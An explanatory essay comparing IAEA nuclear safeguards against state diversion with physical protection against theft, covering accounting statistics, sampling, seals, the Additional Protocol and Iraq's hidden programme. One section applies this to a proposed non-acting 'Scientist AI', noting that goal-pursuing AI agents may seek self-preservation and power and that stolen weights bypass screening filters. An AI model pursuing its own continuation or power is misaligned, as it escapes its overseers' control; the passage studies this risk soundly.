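# Guarding against the state and guarding against the thief: nuclear safeguards, physical protection and the custody of a powerful scientific AI

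## Two suspects and two systems of control

Nuclear safeguards and physical protection are two separate systems for keeping civilian nuclear material out of bombs. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body, uses safeguards to verify that a state is not using nuclear material for weapons. Physical protection consists of the guards, barriers, sensors and procedures that prevent theft and sabotage, and each state is responsible for its own. Physical protection is the core of nuclear security, a wider field that also includes detecting and responding to malicious acts.

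Suppose that a company in a country without nuclear weapons keeps 100 kg of plutonium in a vault for use as reactor fuel. The country's government might take it for a bomb, or somebody might steal it. There are two systems of control because ruling out one risk does little to rule out the other. A government that wants the plutonium does not need to break in, because the guards obey its laws, and a thicker door would not stop it. A government with no interest in nuclear weapons may still tolerate a broken camera and an underpaid night shift. Foreign inspectors who visit every few months and find all 100 kg in place have good evidence about the government's conduct, but rather poor evidence about whether a thief could take the plutonium before their next visit.

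Diversion is the use of guarded material for a forbidden purpose by the party that lawfully holds it. Theft is taking by anyone who has no right to take, whether a stranger or an employee. The host state is the state on whose territory the material lies. The custodian is the body that holds it from day to day, which here is the company and elsewhere may be a ministry or an international organisation. An insider is a person with authorised access who uses it to steal, to sabotage or to help others do so. Whether an employee's act counts as theft or diversion can depend on whose orders she follows. If she carries out a can of plutonium to sell it, she is a thief, but if she does so because her government told her to, she is taking part in a diversion and is probably being loyal to her country. *International vs. Domestic Nuclear Safeguards* (Johnston and Maerli, 2003) makes this point about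 loyalty in people who help a state to cheat inspectors.

### Why plutonium and highly enriched uranium

A bomb requires knowledge, skilled people and material. Coleman's 1976 law-journal article, *International Safeguards Against Non-Government Nuclear Theft*, argued that the first two were already easy to come by. His example was a letter that reached the city of Orlando, Florida, in October 1970. The writer threatened to blow the city up with a hydrogen bomb unless he got $1 million and safe passage out of the country. He enclosed a diagram, which an Air Force armament officer thought would probably work. Officials had gathered the money by the time they learned that he was a 14-year-old honours student. The diagram is perhaps weaker evidence than it seems, since an armament officer is not a bomb designer and Coleman himself put drawing a bomb and building one orders of magnitude apart.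 The US Atomic Energy Commission's reply to Orlando is more telling. The Commission could confirm that no shipments were missing and that nobody had openly removed any material, but it could not rule out that small amounts had leaked away over a long time.

That leaves the material to control, and only some of it matters much. Natural uranium contains very little uranium-235, the isotope that a uranium bomb needs. Most power reactors run on uranium that is slightly enriched in it, which cannot be used directly in an explosive. Highly enriched uranium (HEU) contains at least 20% uranium-235, and at 90% it is weapons-grade. A thief or a government that has a stock of such uranium does not need an enrichment plant.

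A reactor makes plutonium out of uranium as it runs, so every country with a power reactor produces some. Spent fuel is so radioactive that workers need heavy shielding to handle it, which protects the plutonium inside fairly well against theft. A reprocessing plant removes that protection by separating the plutonium from the waste. Coleman expected Europe and Japan to reprocess on a large scale sooner than the United States, because they had little uranium of their own and depended more on imported oil. He thought the fuel fabrication plant was the stage of the fuel cycle most attractive to a thief, because the material there is clean, solid and easy to carry.

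Less than 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium or 8 kg of plutonium could be enough for a nuclear explosion, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Nuclear Security*. Coleman's figures, from the weapons designer Theodore Taylor, were 20 kg and 5 kg. The 100 kg in the vault would therefore make a dozen bombs or more. The Center counts only 20 states with at least a kilogram of weapons-usable material, down from 40 in 2005.

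### The rules against governments

The older body of rules begins with the IAEA's Statute, which came into force on 29 July 1957. The Statute gave the IAEA two jobs that are in tension: to spread nuclear energy around the world and to ensure, as far as it could, that its help did not serve any military purpose. The NPT Briefing Book's *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) reproduces the IAEA's explanation from the 1960s that the technology for peaceful nuclear energy is "closely coupled" with the technology for producing weapon materials.

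From the start, the IAEA's suspect was the government receiving nuclear supplies. In 1961 the agency's executive body, the Board of Governors, approved a definition of diversion as the use by "a recipient State" of supplied materials or equipment to further a military purpose. *The International Atomic Energy Agency and International Safeguards*, which Stieff Research and Development Co. wrote for a 1977 study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, quotes this definition and concludes from it that the IAEA had no legal authority to deal with terrorists or other non-state adversaries.

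These early safeguards were also incomplete. They covered only items that a state had bought under safeguards or had volunteered, and the state could run other plants without inspectors. India had some facilities under IAEA safeguards, but the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, came from facilities outside them.

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force from 5 March 1970, closed that gap for the states that joined it. Each non-nuclear-weapon state promised not to make or acquire nuclear weapons and agreed to accept safeguards on all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities. *Deterring Nuclear Proliferation* (Rosenthal, Fishbone and colleagues, 2019), a textbook from Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States, describes this as replacing a piecemeal system with a comprehensive one. India never joined, so the gap remained there.

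The treaty left the details to agreements between each state and the IAEA, which needed a standard text. The Board of Governors set up a Safeguards Committee in April 1970 to write one, and the committee began work that June. Ungerer (1971), who represented West Germany in Vienna, called the job difficult, although it looked simple formally because the committee only had to draft guidelines for the IAEA's Director General to use in negotiations. By the treaty's first anniversary, according to the IAEA's *Ready for negotiation* (1971), 63 non-nuclear-weapon states had ratified it, and each needed an agreement. The IAEA published a corrected edition of the committee's text as *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972). People in the field call it INFCIRC/153, after its number among the IAEA's information circulars.

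### Why the state kept the keys

Under INFCIRC/153, the state accounts for the nuclear material and controls it. The IAEA checks the state's findings, partly by taking its own measurements, but must avoid unnecessarily duplicating the state's work. The state also guards the material. This arrangement may look odd, since the state is the suspect. INFCIRC/153 does not give the reasons for it, but they are fairly clear from the rules and the politics around them.

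One was resentment. Rosenthal and colleagues recount that many non-nuclear-weapon states objected strongly during the treaty negotiations to a burden from which the nuclear-weapon states were entirely exempt. The United States and then the United Kingdom offered to open their own civilian plants to inspection, so that their industries would bear similar costs. INFCIRC/153 seems to reflect that quarrel. The IAEA must not hamper a state's economic development or interfere unduly in the running of its plants. It may ask only for the minimum information it needs, must protect industrial secrets, and must get the state's consent to each inspector it proposes to send. The original Statute had provided for access "at all times to all places and data" for projects that the IAEA assisted, but governments would not grant that much across their whole nuclear industry.

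Safeguards also had a narrow stated purpose. They serve "the exclusive purpose" of verifying that material does not go into nuclear explosives, which does not include guarding it. Coleman observed that physical protection is fully effective only if it draws on police intelligence and surveillance, which governments would not expose to an international body. Coleman added that the IAEA did not want to become an international police force; its Statute gave it no police powers.

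The negotiators may or may not have dwelt on it, but guards under a government's command also offer no protection against that government. To prevent a diversion by force, the IAEA would have to station armed foreigners at the vault with orders to resist the host state, and it is hard to imagine any government agreeing to that. The IAEA could detect a diversion and raise the alarm, and INFCIRC/153 accordingly gives as its objective "timely detection" and deterrence by the risk of detection.

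Coleman found one phrase that might extend the system to thieves. INFCIRC/153 speaks of diversion to nuclear explosives "or for purposes unknown", which he took as an implicit reference to non-governmental groups. That reading is strained, because the phrase also makes sense as a way to let the IAEA report missing material without first proving what the government did with it. Coleman partly conceded the point when he discussed the penalties, which are a report to the United Nations and the resulting embarrassment. Embarrassment may influence a government, but it would have no effect on a gang that already has the plutonium.

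### The rules against thieves

The first international text on physical protection appeared in 1972, fifteen years after the Statute. Worry about terrorists and criminals had grown, and in March of that year the IAEA convened a panel of experts, whose recommendations it published in June as a booklet known as the Grey Book. The panel recommended physical barriers, badges that are hard to counterfeit, patrols inside and outside the plant, guards on shipments, and a plan for recovering stolen material. None of this was binding. The panel stressed at the outset that protection depended on national systems and that the IAEA would advise a state only if asked. The IAEA reissued the recommendations in 1975 as INFCIRC/225 and published a fifth revision in 2011. Its *Nuclear Security Recommendations on Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities* (2024) is a proposal for a sixth.

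A treaty followed slowly. States signed the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material in 1980, and it entered into force in 1987, according to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2006)518* (2006). Mangan and Kessler, of Sandia National Laboratories and the US State Department, trace the Convention's levels of protection back to the IAEA's recommendations, so to that extent the recommendations had become law. But those levels applied to material only during international transport. In 2003, Johnston and Maerli still complained that no treaty covered the physical protection of material inside a country.

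By then an expert group had reported "a clear need" to strengthen the regime and had drawn up twelve principles of physical protection, which the Board of Governors adopted in September 2001. According to DFAT, Australia's foreign ministry, work on an amendment to the Convention began that December. States adopted the amendment in 2005, extending the Convention's duties to material in domestic use and storage. It entered into force only in 2016, forty-six years after the NPT had obliged states like the one in the example to let inspectors count the plutonium.

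Nobody yet inspects physical protection the way the IAEA inspects nuclear material accounts. Findlay (2024), in *Integrating Nuclear Security Dialogue into the Broader Non-Proliferation Regime*, calls international security inspections a "non-starter" and describes two professional communities with different origins and treaties and little interest in each other's details. The IAEA's security office began in its Department of Safeguards and moved out in 2002. Rosenthal and colleagues leave nuclear terrorism out of their textbook because it is not directly linked to the subject, although they call it one of the most important nuclear issues in the world.

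### One word for both systems

American usage blurs this distinction. At the IAEA in Vienna, "safeguards" means verification of what a state does. The US government, as Johnston and Maerli complained, uses the word loosely for domestic measures against theft, from fences to bookkeeping. At other times it uses the phrase "security and safeguards", where "security" means the guards and "safeguards" means only the control and accounting of material. Coleman, an American, did the same in his title, and wrote "non-governmental diversion" where "theft" would have been clearer.

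Johnston and Maerli thought this confusion did practical harm. Two of the seals that IAEA inspectors used, the metal cup seal and the T-1 seal, began as American devices for domestic use. Staff at US national laboratories told Johnston and Maerli that the makers had modified the seals before the IAEA adopted them, but the two examined the seals and found the changes very minor. A seal good enough to catch a dishonest employee may not be good enough against a government, which owns the building and can set its best laboratories to work on defeating the seal. They also came across assurances that the security fences at Russian nuclear sites would help with treaty monitoring, even though the fences belonged to Russia, the party under inspection.

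### A scientific AI

The two questions about the vault apply with little change to a kind of artificial intelligence that some researchers hope to build. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed a Scientist AI, a powerful system that explains and predicts but does not act. One part would generate theories to account for the data, and another would answer questions by estimating how probable each answer is. They want it to speed up research in fields such as medicine, check the proposed actions of other AI systems for danger, and help build more capable AI safely. They would keep it from acting because they fear AI agents, systems that pursue goals on their own. Nobody knows how to specify a goal that a very capable agent could not satisfy literally with disastrous results, and almost any goal gives an agent a reason to preserve itself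 and gather power. They argue that a system trained only to understand its data should have no such reason. As a further precaution, users could ask for predictions about an imagined world in which the system does not exist, so that it could not use a forecast to steer events. The proposal is a research plan, and its safety claims are arguments about a design.

If the design works, it removes one suspect, the machine, but leaves the people who put questions to it. Bengio and colleagues expect the system's predictions to be good enough for designing experiments, which people need to develop weapons as well as vaccines. An accurate account of how a pathogen spreads, or why a device fails to detonate, is useful for both harmful and peaceful work, much as a reactor is useful for both plutonium and electricity. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a second copy of the system could screen answers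 and withhold those that breach ethical guidelines. But a trained AI model consists of numbers, called weights, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model without the screen. Somebody therefore has to hold the weights, keep others from copying them and decide which questions the system may answer. Like the company with the vault, this custodian holds something that both a thief and its own government may want.

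## How safeguards detect diversion by a state

Safeguards begin with a report from the same government that might be diverting nuclear material. The report lists what material the government has and where, and IAEA inspectors look for ways it could be false. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines the steps and gives the constants that inspectors use to decide how much to check.

### What the state reports

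When an agreement of the INFCIRC/153 type enters into force, the government must send the IAEA an initial report on all its nuclear material within 30 days of the end of that month. Ore in the ground is not included, and the full procedures apply once uranium is pure enough for enrichment or for making fuel. The government also describes every plant, including its layout, the material it handles and how the operator measures that material. For a new plant, it must send the first description as soon as it decides to build. Before the Board of Governors tightened the rule in 1992, the government could wait until 180 days before the first nuclear material arrived. The extra time lets inspectors compare a half-built plant with its drawings, which is much harder once concrete covers the pipes and there is radiation inside them.

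The IAEA uses the drawings to divide the plant into material balance areas, zones where everything that enters, leaves or stays can be measured. The plutonium vault in the earlier example would be one. The operator keeps a ledger for each zone, and the government reports the changes to the IAEA every month. Typically once a year, the operator takes an inventory of all the material, and the government sends the IAEA the list and the resulting balance within 30 days.

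Inspectors compare these reports with the plant's records, and the records with the material. They count the containers, check the numbers on them and weigh them. Some plutonium atoms split spontaneously and give off several neutrons at once, so inspectors can estimate how much plutonium a closed can holds by using a detector that counts neutrons arriving together. Spent fuel under water gives off a blue glow, which helps inspectors tell a fuel assembly from a dummy. When they need more accuracy, they send a small sample of the material to the IAEA's laboratory at Seibersdorf in Austria. The IAEA reports that its staff carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field in 2024, at over 1,300 facilities and other locations.

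The rules also give the government some protection. It normally gets at least 24 hours' notice of a routine inspection at sites with plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, and a week's notice elsewhere, although the IAEA may make some routine inspections unannounced. On routine inspections, inspectors may go only to agreed points in the plant. A sealed store like the vault has to accept at most 50 person-days of routine inspection a year. For a plant that handles plutonium, the limit is 30 × √L person-days a year, where L is in effect the plant's stock or its annual flow in kilograms, whichever is larger. A plant with a flow of 8,000 kg would have to accept up to about 2,700 person-days, or about seven inspectors every day of the year. Because of the square root, the maximum inspection time per kilogram falls as L increases.

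### How much and how soon

Inspectors cannot investigate every missing gram, so the IAEA uses a unit called the significant quantity, the approximate amount of nuclear material at which the possibility of making a first bomb cannot be ruled out. It is 8 kg for plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 for HEU, and 75 kg of uranium-235 for uranium enriched to less than 20%. Because the uranium figures count only that isotope, a significant quantity of uranium weighs 125 kg if it is enriched to exactly 20%, and nearly two tonnes if it is power-reactor fuel enriched to 4%. The figure for low-enriched uranium is probably higher because further enrichment leaves some of the uranium-235 in the waste.

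These amounts allow for material lost in manufacture, so the bomb itself would contain less. They may still be too high. Theodore Taylor's figure for plutonium, which Coleman used, was 5 kg, and manufacturing loss may explain only part of the difference between 5 and 8 kg. If so, a government with good designers could make a bomb from slightly less than the amount inspectors look for.

Detection is useful only if it comes before the bomb is finished, so the glossary estimates how long a government would need to turn each material into finished metal components. Starting from plutonium or HEU metal, it would need seven to ten days. Pure compounds such as plutonium oxide would take one to three weeks, and spent fuel one to three months, because the government must first separate the plutonium. Low-enriched or natural uranium would take three to twelve months. These estimates are deliberately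 pessimistic. They assume that the government has already built the necessary plants, practised on dummy material and finished the non-nuclear parts of the weapon, though most countries have surely not done all of this.

The IAEA's traditional timeliness goals roughly follow these estimates. Inspectors aim to detect a diversion within one month for plutonium and HEU outside spent fuel, within three months for the same materials inside spent fuel, and within one year for low-enriched and natural uranium. A government that took plutonium metal the day after an inspection could have its components ready in ten days, almost three weeks before the next inspection was due. Transport and final assembly would take further time, so inspectors might still detect the diversion before the bomb was finished, but perhaps not long before. Monthly inspection looks like a compromise between that risk and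 the cost of visiting more often.

The IAEA (2025) now describes timeliness goals as performance targets for the frequency and intensity of its checks. Failure to meet a target does not show that any nuclear material is missing. When the IAEA reported in 2025 that its verification of Iran's highly enriched uranium was overdue, it meant that the agency lacked up-to-date knowledge of the material.

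### Material unaccounted for

At a store full of sealed cans, the accounts are simple. If the ledger lists 50 cans and the inspector counts 49, somebody has to explain the difference. A reprocessing plant is much harder, because the operator dissolves spent fuel in acid and the plutonium moves through tanks and pipes as a liquid. Some of it sticks to the equipment, some goes out with the waste, and every measurement along the way has an error. The accounts of such a plant almost never balance exactly. The difference is the material unaccounted for (MUF):

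MUF = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg in spent fuel, ships 7,950 kg and finds 530 kg at the end. According to the books, it should have 550 kg, so the MUF is 20 kg, or two and a half significant quantities. Whether this is alarming depends on how accurately the plant can measure. The glossary gives an expected uncertainty of 1% for a plutonium reprocessing plant, which the IAEA set in the 1970s from operating experience. For a flow of 8,000 kg, this means a standard deviation of 80 kg, so a MUF of 20 kg is ordinary.

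The IAEA must choose how large MUF has to be to trigger an alarm. If it accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing is missing, the threshold is 1.645 standard deviations, or about 132 kg. A true loss of 132 kg would cross that threshold only half the time, because measurement error is as likely to hide some of the loss as to exaggerate it. For a 95% chance of detection, the loss must be another 1.645 standard deviations larger, for a total of 3.29 × 80 kg, or about 263 kg. This is 33 significant quantities. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the glossary's example, the loss needed for a 95% chance of detection rises to about 318 kg, or 40 significant quantities.

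The annual balance is close to useless for detecting the loss of one significant quantity, 8 kg, which is a single bomb's worth. With the threshold at 132 kg, such a loss would set off the alarm about 6% of the time, compared with 5% when nothing has been taken. Better instruments alone will not solve the problem. To detect 8 kg with the same confidence, the plant would need a standard deviation of about 2.4 kg, or 0.03% of its flow, which is 33 times better than the 1% standard.

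A government can hide a diversion without falsifying its records. It takes the plutonium, records the stock that actually remains and lets the loss appear as material unaccounted for (MUF). The glossary calls this "diversion into MUF". The operator can also reduce a suspicious MUF by overstating how much plutonium went into the waste. Waste is the least accurate part of the accounts, with an expected uncertainty of 25% for a separate waste store.

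Large plants therefore need more than an annual balance. One addition is near real time accountancy, in which the operator keeps detailed figures on stocks and flows, with their uncertainties, and sends them to the IAEA almost immediately. The IAEA can then draw up a balance far more often. The example plant handles only about 667 kg a month. With an uncertainty of 1%, the standard deviation is 6.7 kg, and the loss that the IAEA would have a 95% chance of detecting falls to about 22 kg, or just under three significant quantities. This figure is somewhat optimistic because it leaves out the uncertainty about what is in the tanks and pipes when the balance is drawn up. Twelve monthly tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, would also give a 46% chance of at least one false alarm a year, so the IAEA would have to set each threshold higher.

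Monthly balances help most against a government that takes a lot at once. One that took 0.7 kg a month would have a significant quantity after a year, and no single month would look unusual. Adding the months together helps only partly, because random errors tend to cancel out over time, but errors from a badly calibrated instrument go in the same direction every month and add up.

For this reason the IAEA also watches the routes by which plutonium could leave. Inspectors check that the plant matches its drawings and has no extra pipes. Radiation detectors run continuously at openings and measuring points, and cameras record movements. At plants with large amounts of plutonium, the rules also allow continuous inspection, in which inspectors witness the main operations. These measures surely make a slow diversion much harder. But nobody can express a camera's contribution in kilograms, so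 any conclusion that the measures close the gap depends on judgement about the routes that remain.

### Checking a sample

Falsified books call for a different check. Suppose that an operator empties some containers in a store and leaves the ledger as it was. The balance comes out perfectly, because the operator goes on counting the empty containers as full. Only an inspector who measures one of them will notice. Measuring every container may take too long, so inspectors choose some at random, and the glossary gives a formula for how many:

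n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/d))

N is the number of containers in the store, β is the chance the IAEA is prepared to accept of missing the diversion, and d is the smallest number of containers that the government would have to empty to get a significant quantity. If inspectors check a fraction f of the containers, they miss any given empty one with probability 1 − f, and they miss all d of them with probability about (1 − f)^d. Setting this equal to β and solving for f gives the formula.

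A government that wants 8 kg of plutonium from a store of 100 containers, each holding 2 kg, must empty four of them. For a 90% chance of finding at least one, β is 0.1 and the formula gives 43.8, so inspectors check 44. An exact calculation gives a chance of nearly 91%, because inspectors do not check the same container twice. The IAEA also accepts a lower chance of detection where the material is less sensitive or the route to a bomb is longer. A 50% chance would require checking 16 containers, and a 20% chance only six.

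Inspectors have to check more containers as the store grows. With 1,000 such containers, the government would still need to empty only four, but inspectors would have to check 438 to keep the same 90% chance of finding at least one of them. Larger stocks therefore give a government more places to hide the same diversion of material it lawfully holds.

A careful government would take only part of the material from each container. If it took 1 kg from each of eight containers, checking 26 would give a 90% chance of picking at least one of the eight, but the instrument must be able to detect that a container is half full. If it took 80 g from every container, checking any one of them would reveal the diversion, but only with a measurement accurate to well within 4%. Inspectors therefore divide their sample among several methods. They test most of the containers with a quick check for radiation,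 measure fewer with a better instrument, and send material from a handful to the laboratory. The calculation for 44 containers assumes that the chosen method detects every defect.

It also assumes that the government cannot cover the shortfall before the inspector arrives, for example by borrowing material from another plant for the day. To counter this, the IAEA inspects both plants at the same time or arrives at short notice on random dates. At some fuel plants, the operator commits to its figures in advance by sending them daily to an electronic mailbox, and an inspector can later compare them with the material at the plant.

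### Seals and cameras

To avoid repeatedly measuring the same container, inspectors rely on continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record showing that nobody has moved or altered the material since they verified it. Seals and cameras maintain this record when no inspector is there.

A seal joins the movable parts of a container or door so that nobody can open them without leaving a trace, but it does not keep anyone out. A passive seal, such as a wire loop closed by a uniquely marked body, works only once. Depending on the type, an inspector examines it on the spot or sends it back to Vienna. An active seal has a battery and electronics that monitor a loop, often of optical fibre, and log every opening. Inspectors have to examine the container as well as the seal, because someone could cut a hole in the back without disturbing the seal. Cameras and radiation detectors also record movements,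 and some governments allow the IAEA to receive the data remotely.

All this equipment sits in a building that belongs to the party being inspected, which was part of Johnston and Maerli's worry about the IAEA's seals. According to the glossary, the IAEA protects its equipment by reviewing its vulnerability before authorising it, sometimes with outside experts, and by authenticating and encrypting the data. Equipment that the IAEA shares with a government or plant operator to save money and effort is a harder case. The arrangements for joint use are supposed to keep the IAEA's conclusions independent, but a party that helps run a camera is bound to learn something about how to defeat it.

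Workers sometimes break seals by accident or in emergencies, and cameras fail, so a broken seal or a blank recording does not prove a diversion. The final test is to measure the material again, which is subject to the uncertainties described in the previous sections. Where measuring again would be difficult, as with spent fuel in a closed cask, the IAEA normally applies two independent measures so that the record survives if one fails.

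### Material that nobody declared

Accounts, samples and seals all deal with material that the government has declared. A government that wants a bomb could leave that material in place and build a small secret plant to process unreported uranium, in which case its accounts would be correct but incomplete.

INFCIRC/153 had always covered undeclared material too, but in practice inspectors concentrated on declared plants. This changed in the 1990s after the IAEA found undeclared material and activities in some countries with comprehensive agreements, including Iraq. In 1993 it began a programme to improve its checks that states' declarations were complete. It could make some of the changes under its existing powers, but others required new legal authority, so in 1997 the Board of Governors approved a model Additional Protocol that each government could add to its agreement.

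A government with an Additional Protocol must tell the IAEA about much more than its nuclear material. It must also report its uranium mines, its research on enrichment and reprocessing, the buildings at its nuclear sites, its manufacture of nuclear equipment and its exports of certain items. A workshop that makes centrifuge parts may contain no uranium, but it matters a great deal to anyone looking for a hidden enrichment plant. The government must submit its first declaration within 180 days of the protocol taking effect and update it every year.

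Inspectors also gain "complementary access" under the Protocol. They can visit any place on a nuclear site, usually with 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice if they are already there for an inspection. To resolve a question or an inconsistency, they can also visit other declared locations and sometimes places the government has not declared. The IAEA must not check the declarations "mechanistically or systematically". The government may ask for managed access, in which it hides commercial secrets or information that would help to make weapons, as long as inspectors can still do their work. If it cannot provide access to some places, it may offer another means of satisfying the IAEA. Without the Protocol, INFCIRC/153 allows special inspections at further locations only after consultation and with the government's agreement.

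Environmental sampling makes these visits more useful. An inspector wipes a surface with very clean cotton cloth, and laboratories look for particles of uranium or plutonium a few thousandths of a millimetre across and can measure the isotopes in a single one. If inspectors find particles enriched to 60% at a plant that has declared enrichment of no more than 5%, the government has to explain them, even if it removed the material years ago and cleaned the building. The explanation may be innocent, because the particles could have come from another sample, second-hand equipment or the inspectors' own clothes. To avoid contaminating the samples, inspectors work in pairs and first take a swipe from their own hands and clothing.

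The IAEA cannot take samples at a secret plant until it knows where to look. The Protocol provides for sampling across a wide area, but the IAEA may not ask for it until the Board of Governors has approved the method. The IAEA chooses where to look using satellite images, trade records, scientific papers, patents and information that other governments volunteer. Those governments may have their own motives for accusing a neighbour, so the IAEA has good reason to check their information against what it can observe itself. The IAEA says that the great majority of its information comes from the state's own reports and from the IAEA's inspections and evaluations.

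The Additional Protocol is also voluntary. As of 30 June 2025, it was in force in 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). A government planning a secret plant has a reason to stay out, though most of the other 47 states probably have more ordinary reasons.

### A plan for each state

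In the early 1990s, the IAEA planned its inspections from a standard list for each type of plant. The agency treated countries alike. It assumed that any of them might have whatever else it needed to turn diverted material into a weapon, and took little account of whether a country actually did. Since the early 2000s, the IAEA has been replacing these lists with a state-level approach, which uses a separate plan for each country.

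IAEA staff begin the plan by analysing every technically plausible route to one significant quantity of metal for a bomb. One route might start with spent fuel from a declared reactor, continue with secret reprocessing at a declared plant and finish at an undeclared workshop that makes the metal. The staff estimate how long each route would take the country. They class two years or less as near term, two to five years as medium term and five years or more as long term. Short routes and routes involving separated plutonium, HEU, enrichment or reprocessing get the highest detection goals. The staff then decide which steps to watch, how often and how closely.

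This approach has an advantage over watching declared stocks alone, because the IAEA needs to catch only one step to expose the whole route. If a route has three steps and inspectors have an independent 50% chance of detecting each, the government has only a one-in-eight chance of completing it unnoticed. The weakness is that some of these chances are hard to estimate. There is a formula for the chance of finding half-empty containers, but no comparable one for the chance of finding a workshop whose location inspectors don't know. To make its estimates more consistent, the IAEA defined a model secret plant with standard processing times, with help from experts from the European Commission and 13 countries, including the United States and Russia.

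Some governments may fear that individual plans for each country invite favouritism. The IAEA says it considers what a country can do and does not judge what its government intends. This rule makes the system easier to accept, but it also means spending effort on capable countries that few people suspect. The effort falls somewhat once the IAEA is satisfied that a country has no hidden activities. For example, diverted spent fuel is of little use to a government without a secret reprocessing plant, so inspectors can visit the fuel less often.

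By mid-2025, the IAEA had applied its latest method to 45 countries, all of which it already regarded as having no undeclared material. For nearly all of them, the expected number of field visits stayed the same or fell. The plans are kept secret, which keeps a government from learning exactly where the gaps are but also prevents outsiders from judging how good the plans are.

### The yearly conclusion

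After each inspection, usually within 60 days, the IAEA sends the government a statement of what it did and found. It follows up discrepancies, many of which turn out to be bookkeeping errors. A group of its staff then combines everything the IAEA knows about the country, and other staff review the findings. The IAEA reports its conclusions to the Board of Governors once a year.

The wording of the IAEA's conclusion about a country depends on how much inspectors were able to check. For a country with a comprehensive agreement, the IAEA may conclude that "declared nuclear material" remained in peaceful activities, meaning that it found no sign that the government had diverted what it reported. For a country that also has an Additional Protocol, the IAEA may conclude that "all nuclear material" remained in peaceful activities. It calls this the broader conclusion and first drew one in 1999.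 To reach it, the IAEA must have found no indication of diversion, of undeclared production at declared plants, or of undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country.

The IAEA's figures for 2024 cover 190 states:

| States | Number | Conclusion for 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol, evaluation complete | 75 | All nuclear material remained peaceful |
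| Comprehensive agreement and Additional Protocol, evaluation under way | 61 | Declared nuclear material remained peaceful |
| Comprehensive agreement without an Additional Protocol | 31 | Declared nuclear material remained peaceful |
| Comprehensive agreement with an outdated small quantities protocol | 15 | None |
| India, Israel and Pakistan | 3 | Items under safeguards remained peaceful |
| The five nuclear-weapon states | 5 | Material under safeguards remained peaceful or left as the agreements allow |

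For 2025, the IAEA again drew the broader conclusion for 75 countries and was still evaluating 63, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026). So the IAEA's most favourable finding covers fewer than half of the countries where it works.

The IAEA can leave an evaluation unfinished without accusing the state of anything. Ukraine did not receive the broader conclusion for 2025 because the IAEA could not reach some of the country's declared material, for reasons outside Ukraine's control. The IAEA found no sign of a proliferation problem there. Iran's case is more serious. According to the European Union's statement, the IAEA could draw no conclusion for 2025 about material previously declared at several Iranian facilities.

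The 15 countries with no conclusion have little or no nuclear material, and under a 1974 protocol they need not send an initial report or admit inspectors. The Board of Governors recognised this as a weakness in 2005 and approved a stricter text, but each government has to accept the change. By mid-2025, 13 still had the old version in operation. Most of these countries are probably harmless, but the IAEA cannot confirm this.

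The broader conclusion is good evidence, especially when the IAEA reaches it year after year using different kinds of information. But it still rests on inspectors having looked and found nothing, so its worth depends on how likely they were to find something if it was there. The IAEA says that absolute assurance is impossible and claims to offer only credible assurance.

A country without nuclear weapons can also lawfully take nuclear material out of the usual safeguards procedures for a permitted military use, such as a submarine reactor. The NPT forbids such a country to make nuclear explosives, but not to use reactors in submarines. Under INFCIRC/153, the government must promise not to use the material for weapons and must agree with the IAEA on the period or circumstances in which the procedures will not apply. During that time, inspectors lose their normal means of checking the promise,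 and they cannot easily count fuel in a submarine at sea. Consultations between the IAEA and governments planning such submarines were continuing in 2026.

### The five nuclear-weapon states

China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are nuclear-weapon states under the NPT because each had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The treaty does not require them to accept safeguards, but all five now have voluntary offer agreements with the IAEA. Early American and British offers to open civilian plants to inspection led to these agreements.

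Under such an agreement, the government lists the civilian material and plants it is willing to open, and the IAEA chooses which of them to inspect. The IAEA may use the same seals and measurements as elsewhere, but it checks only whether material has left safeguards in a way the agreement does not permit. For 2024, it accordingly concluded that material in the selected facilities stayed in peaceful activities or "had been withdrawn from safeguards as provided for in the agreements". These governments may also choose which parts of the Additional Protocol to accept, whereas a country with a comprehensive agreement has to accept all of it.

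A favourable conclusion about France or the United States therefore reveals little about how its government uses nuclear technology in general. The IAEA does not try to establish that all the country's nuclear material is peaceful, which would be false, or even that all its civilian material stays civilian. Inspectors may visit only the plants the government has agreed to offer, and material may leave safeguards on the terms it has agreed to.

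## What happened when states were suspected or caught

Safeguards can detect a diversion, and the fear of detection may deter one, but they cannot prevent one. The historical record is fairly good on what inspectors have detected but much weaker on deterrence, because a government that considers a diversion and decides against it is unlikely to say so. The famous cases therefore probably make safeguards look less effective than they are, but they show what happens after inspectors find something or miss it.

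### Iraq: right about the fuel, wrong about the country

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969 and accepted comprehensive safeguards. About twice a year, IAEA inspectors went to Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad, to check the fuel of two research reactors, one Soviet and one French. Much of this fuel was HEU. Each time, the inspectors correctly found that it was all there.

In other buildings at Tuwaitha, which the inspectors did not visit, Iraqi scientists were learning to enrich uranium with large electromagnets. The United States had used this method in the Second World War and then dropped it as wasteful. Iraq built a production plant at Tarmiya and started a second at Ash Sharqat. It also worked on centrifuges and bomb design. Iraq declared none of this, and foreign intelligence services missed most of the electromagnetic work too.

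The programme came to light because Iraq lost the war that followed its invasion of Kuwait in August 1990. The Security Council's ceasefire terms of April 1991 let inspectors go anywhere in the country. That June they photographed lorries carrying the magnets away from a military site while Iraqi guards fired into the air, and in July Iraq admitted to the enrichment programme. Inspectors had uncovered in a few months what roughly a decade of ordinary visits had missed, but few governments will accept inspection on those terms.

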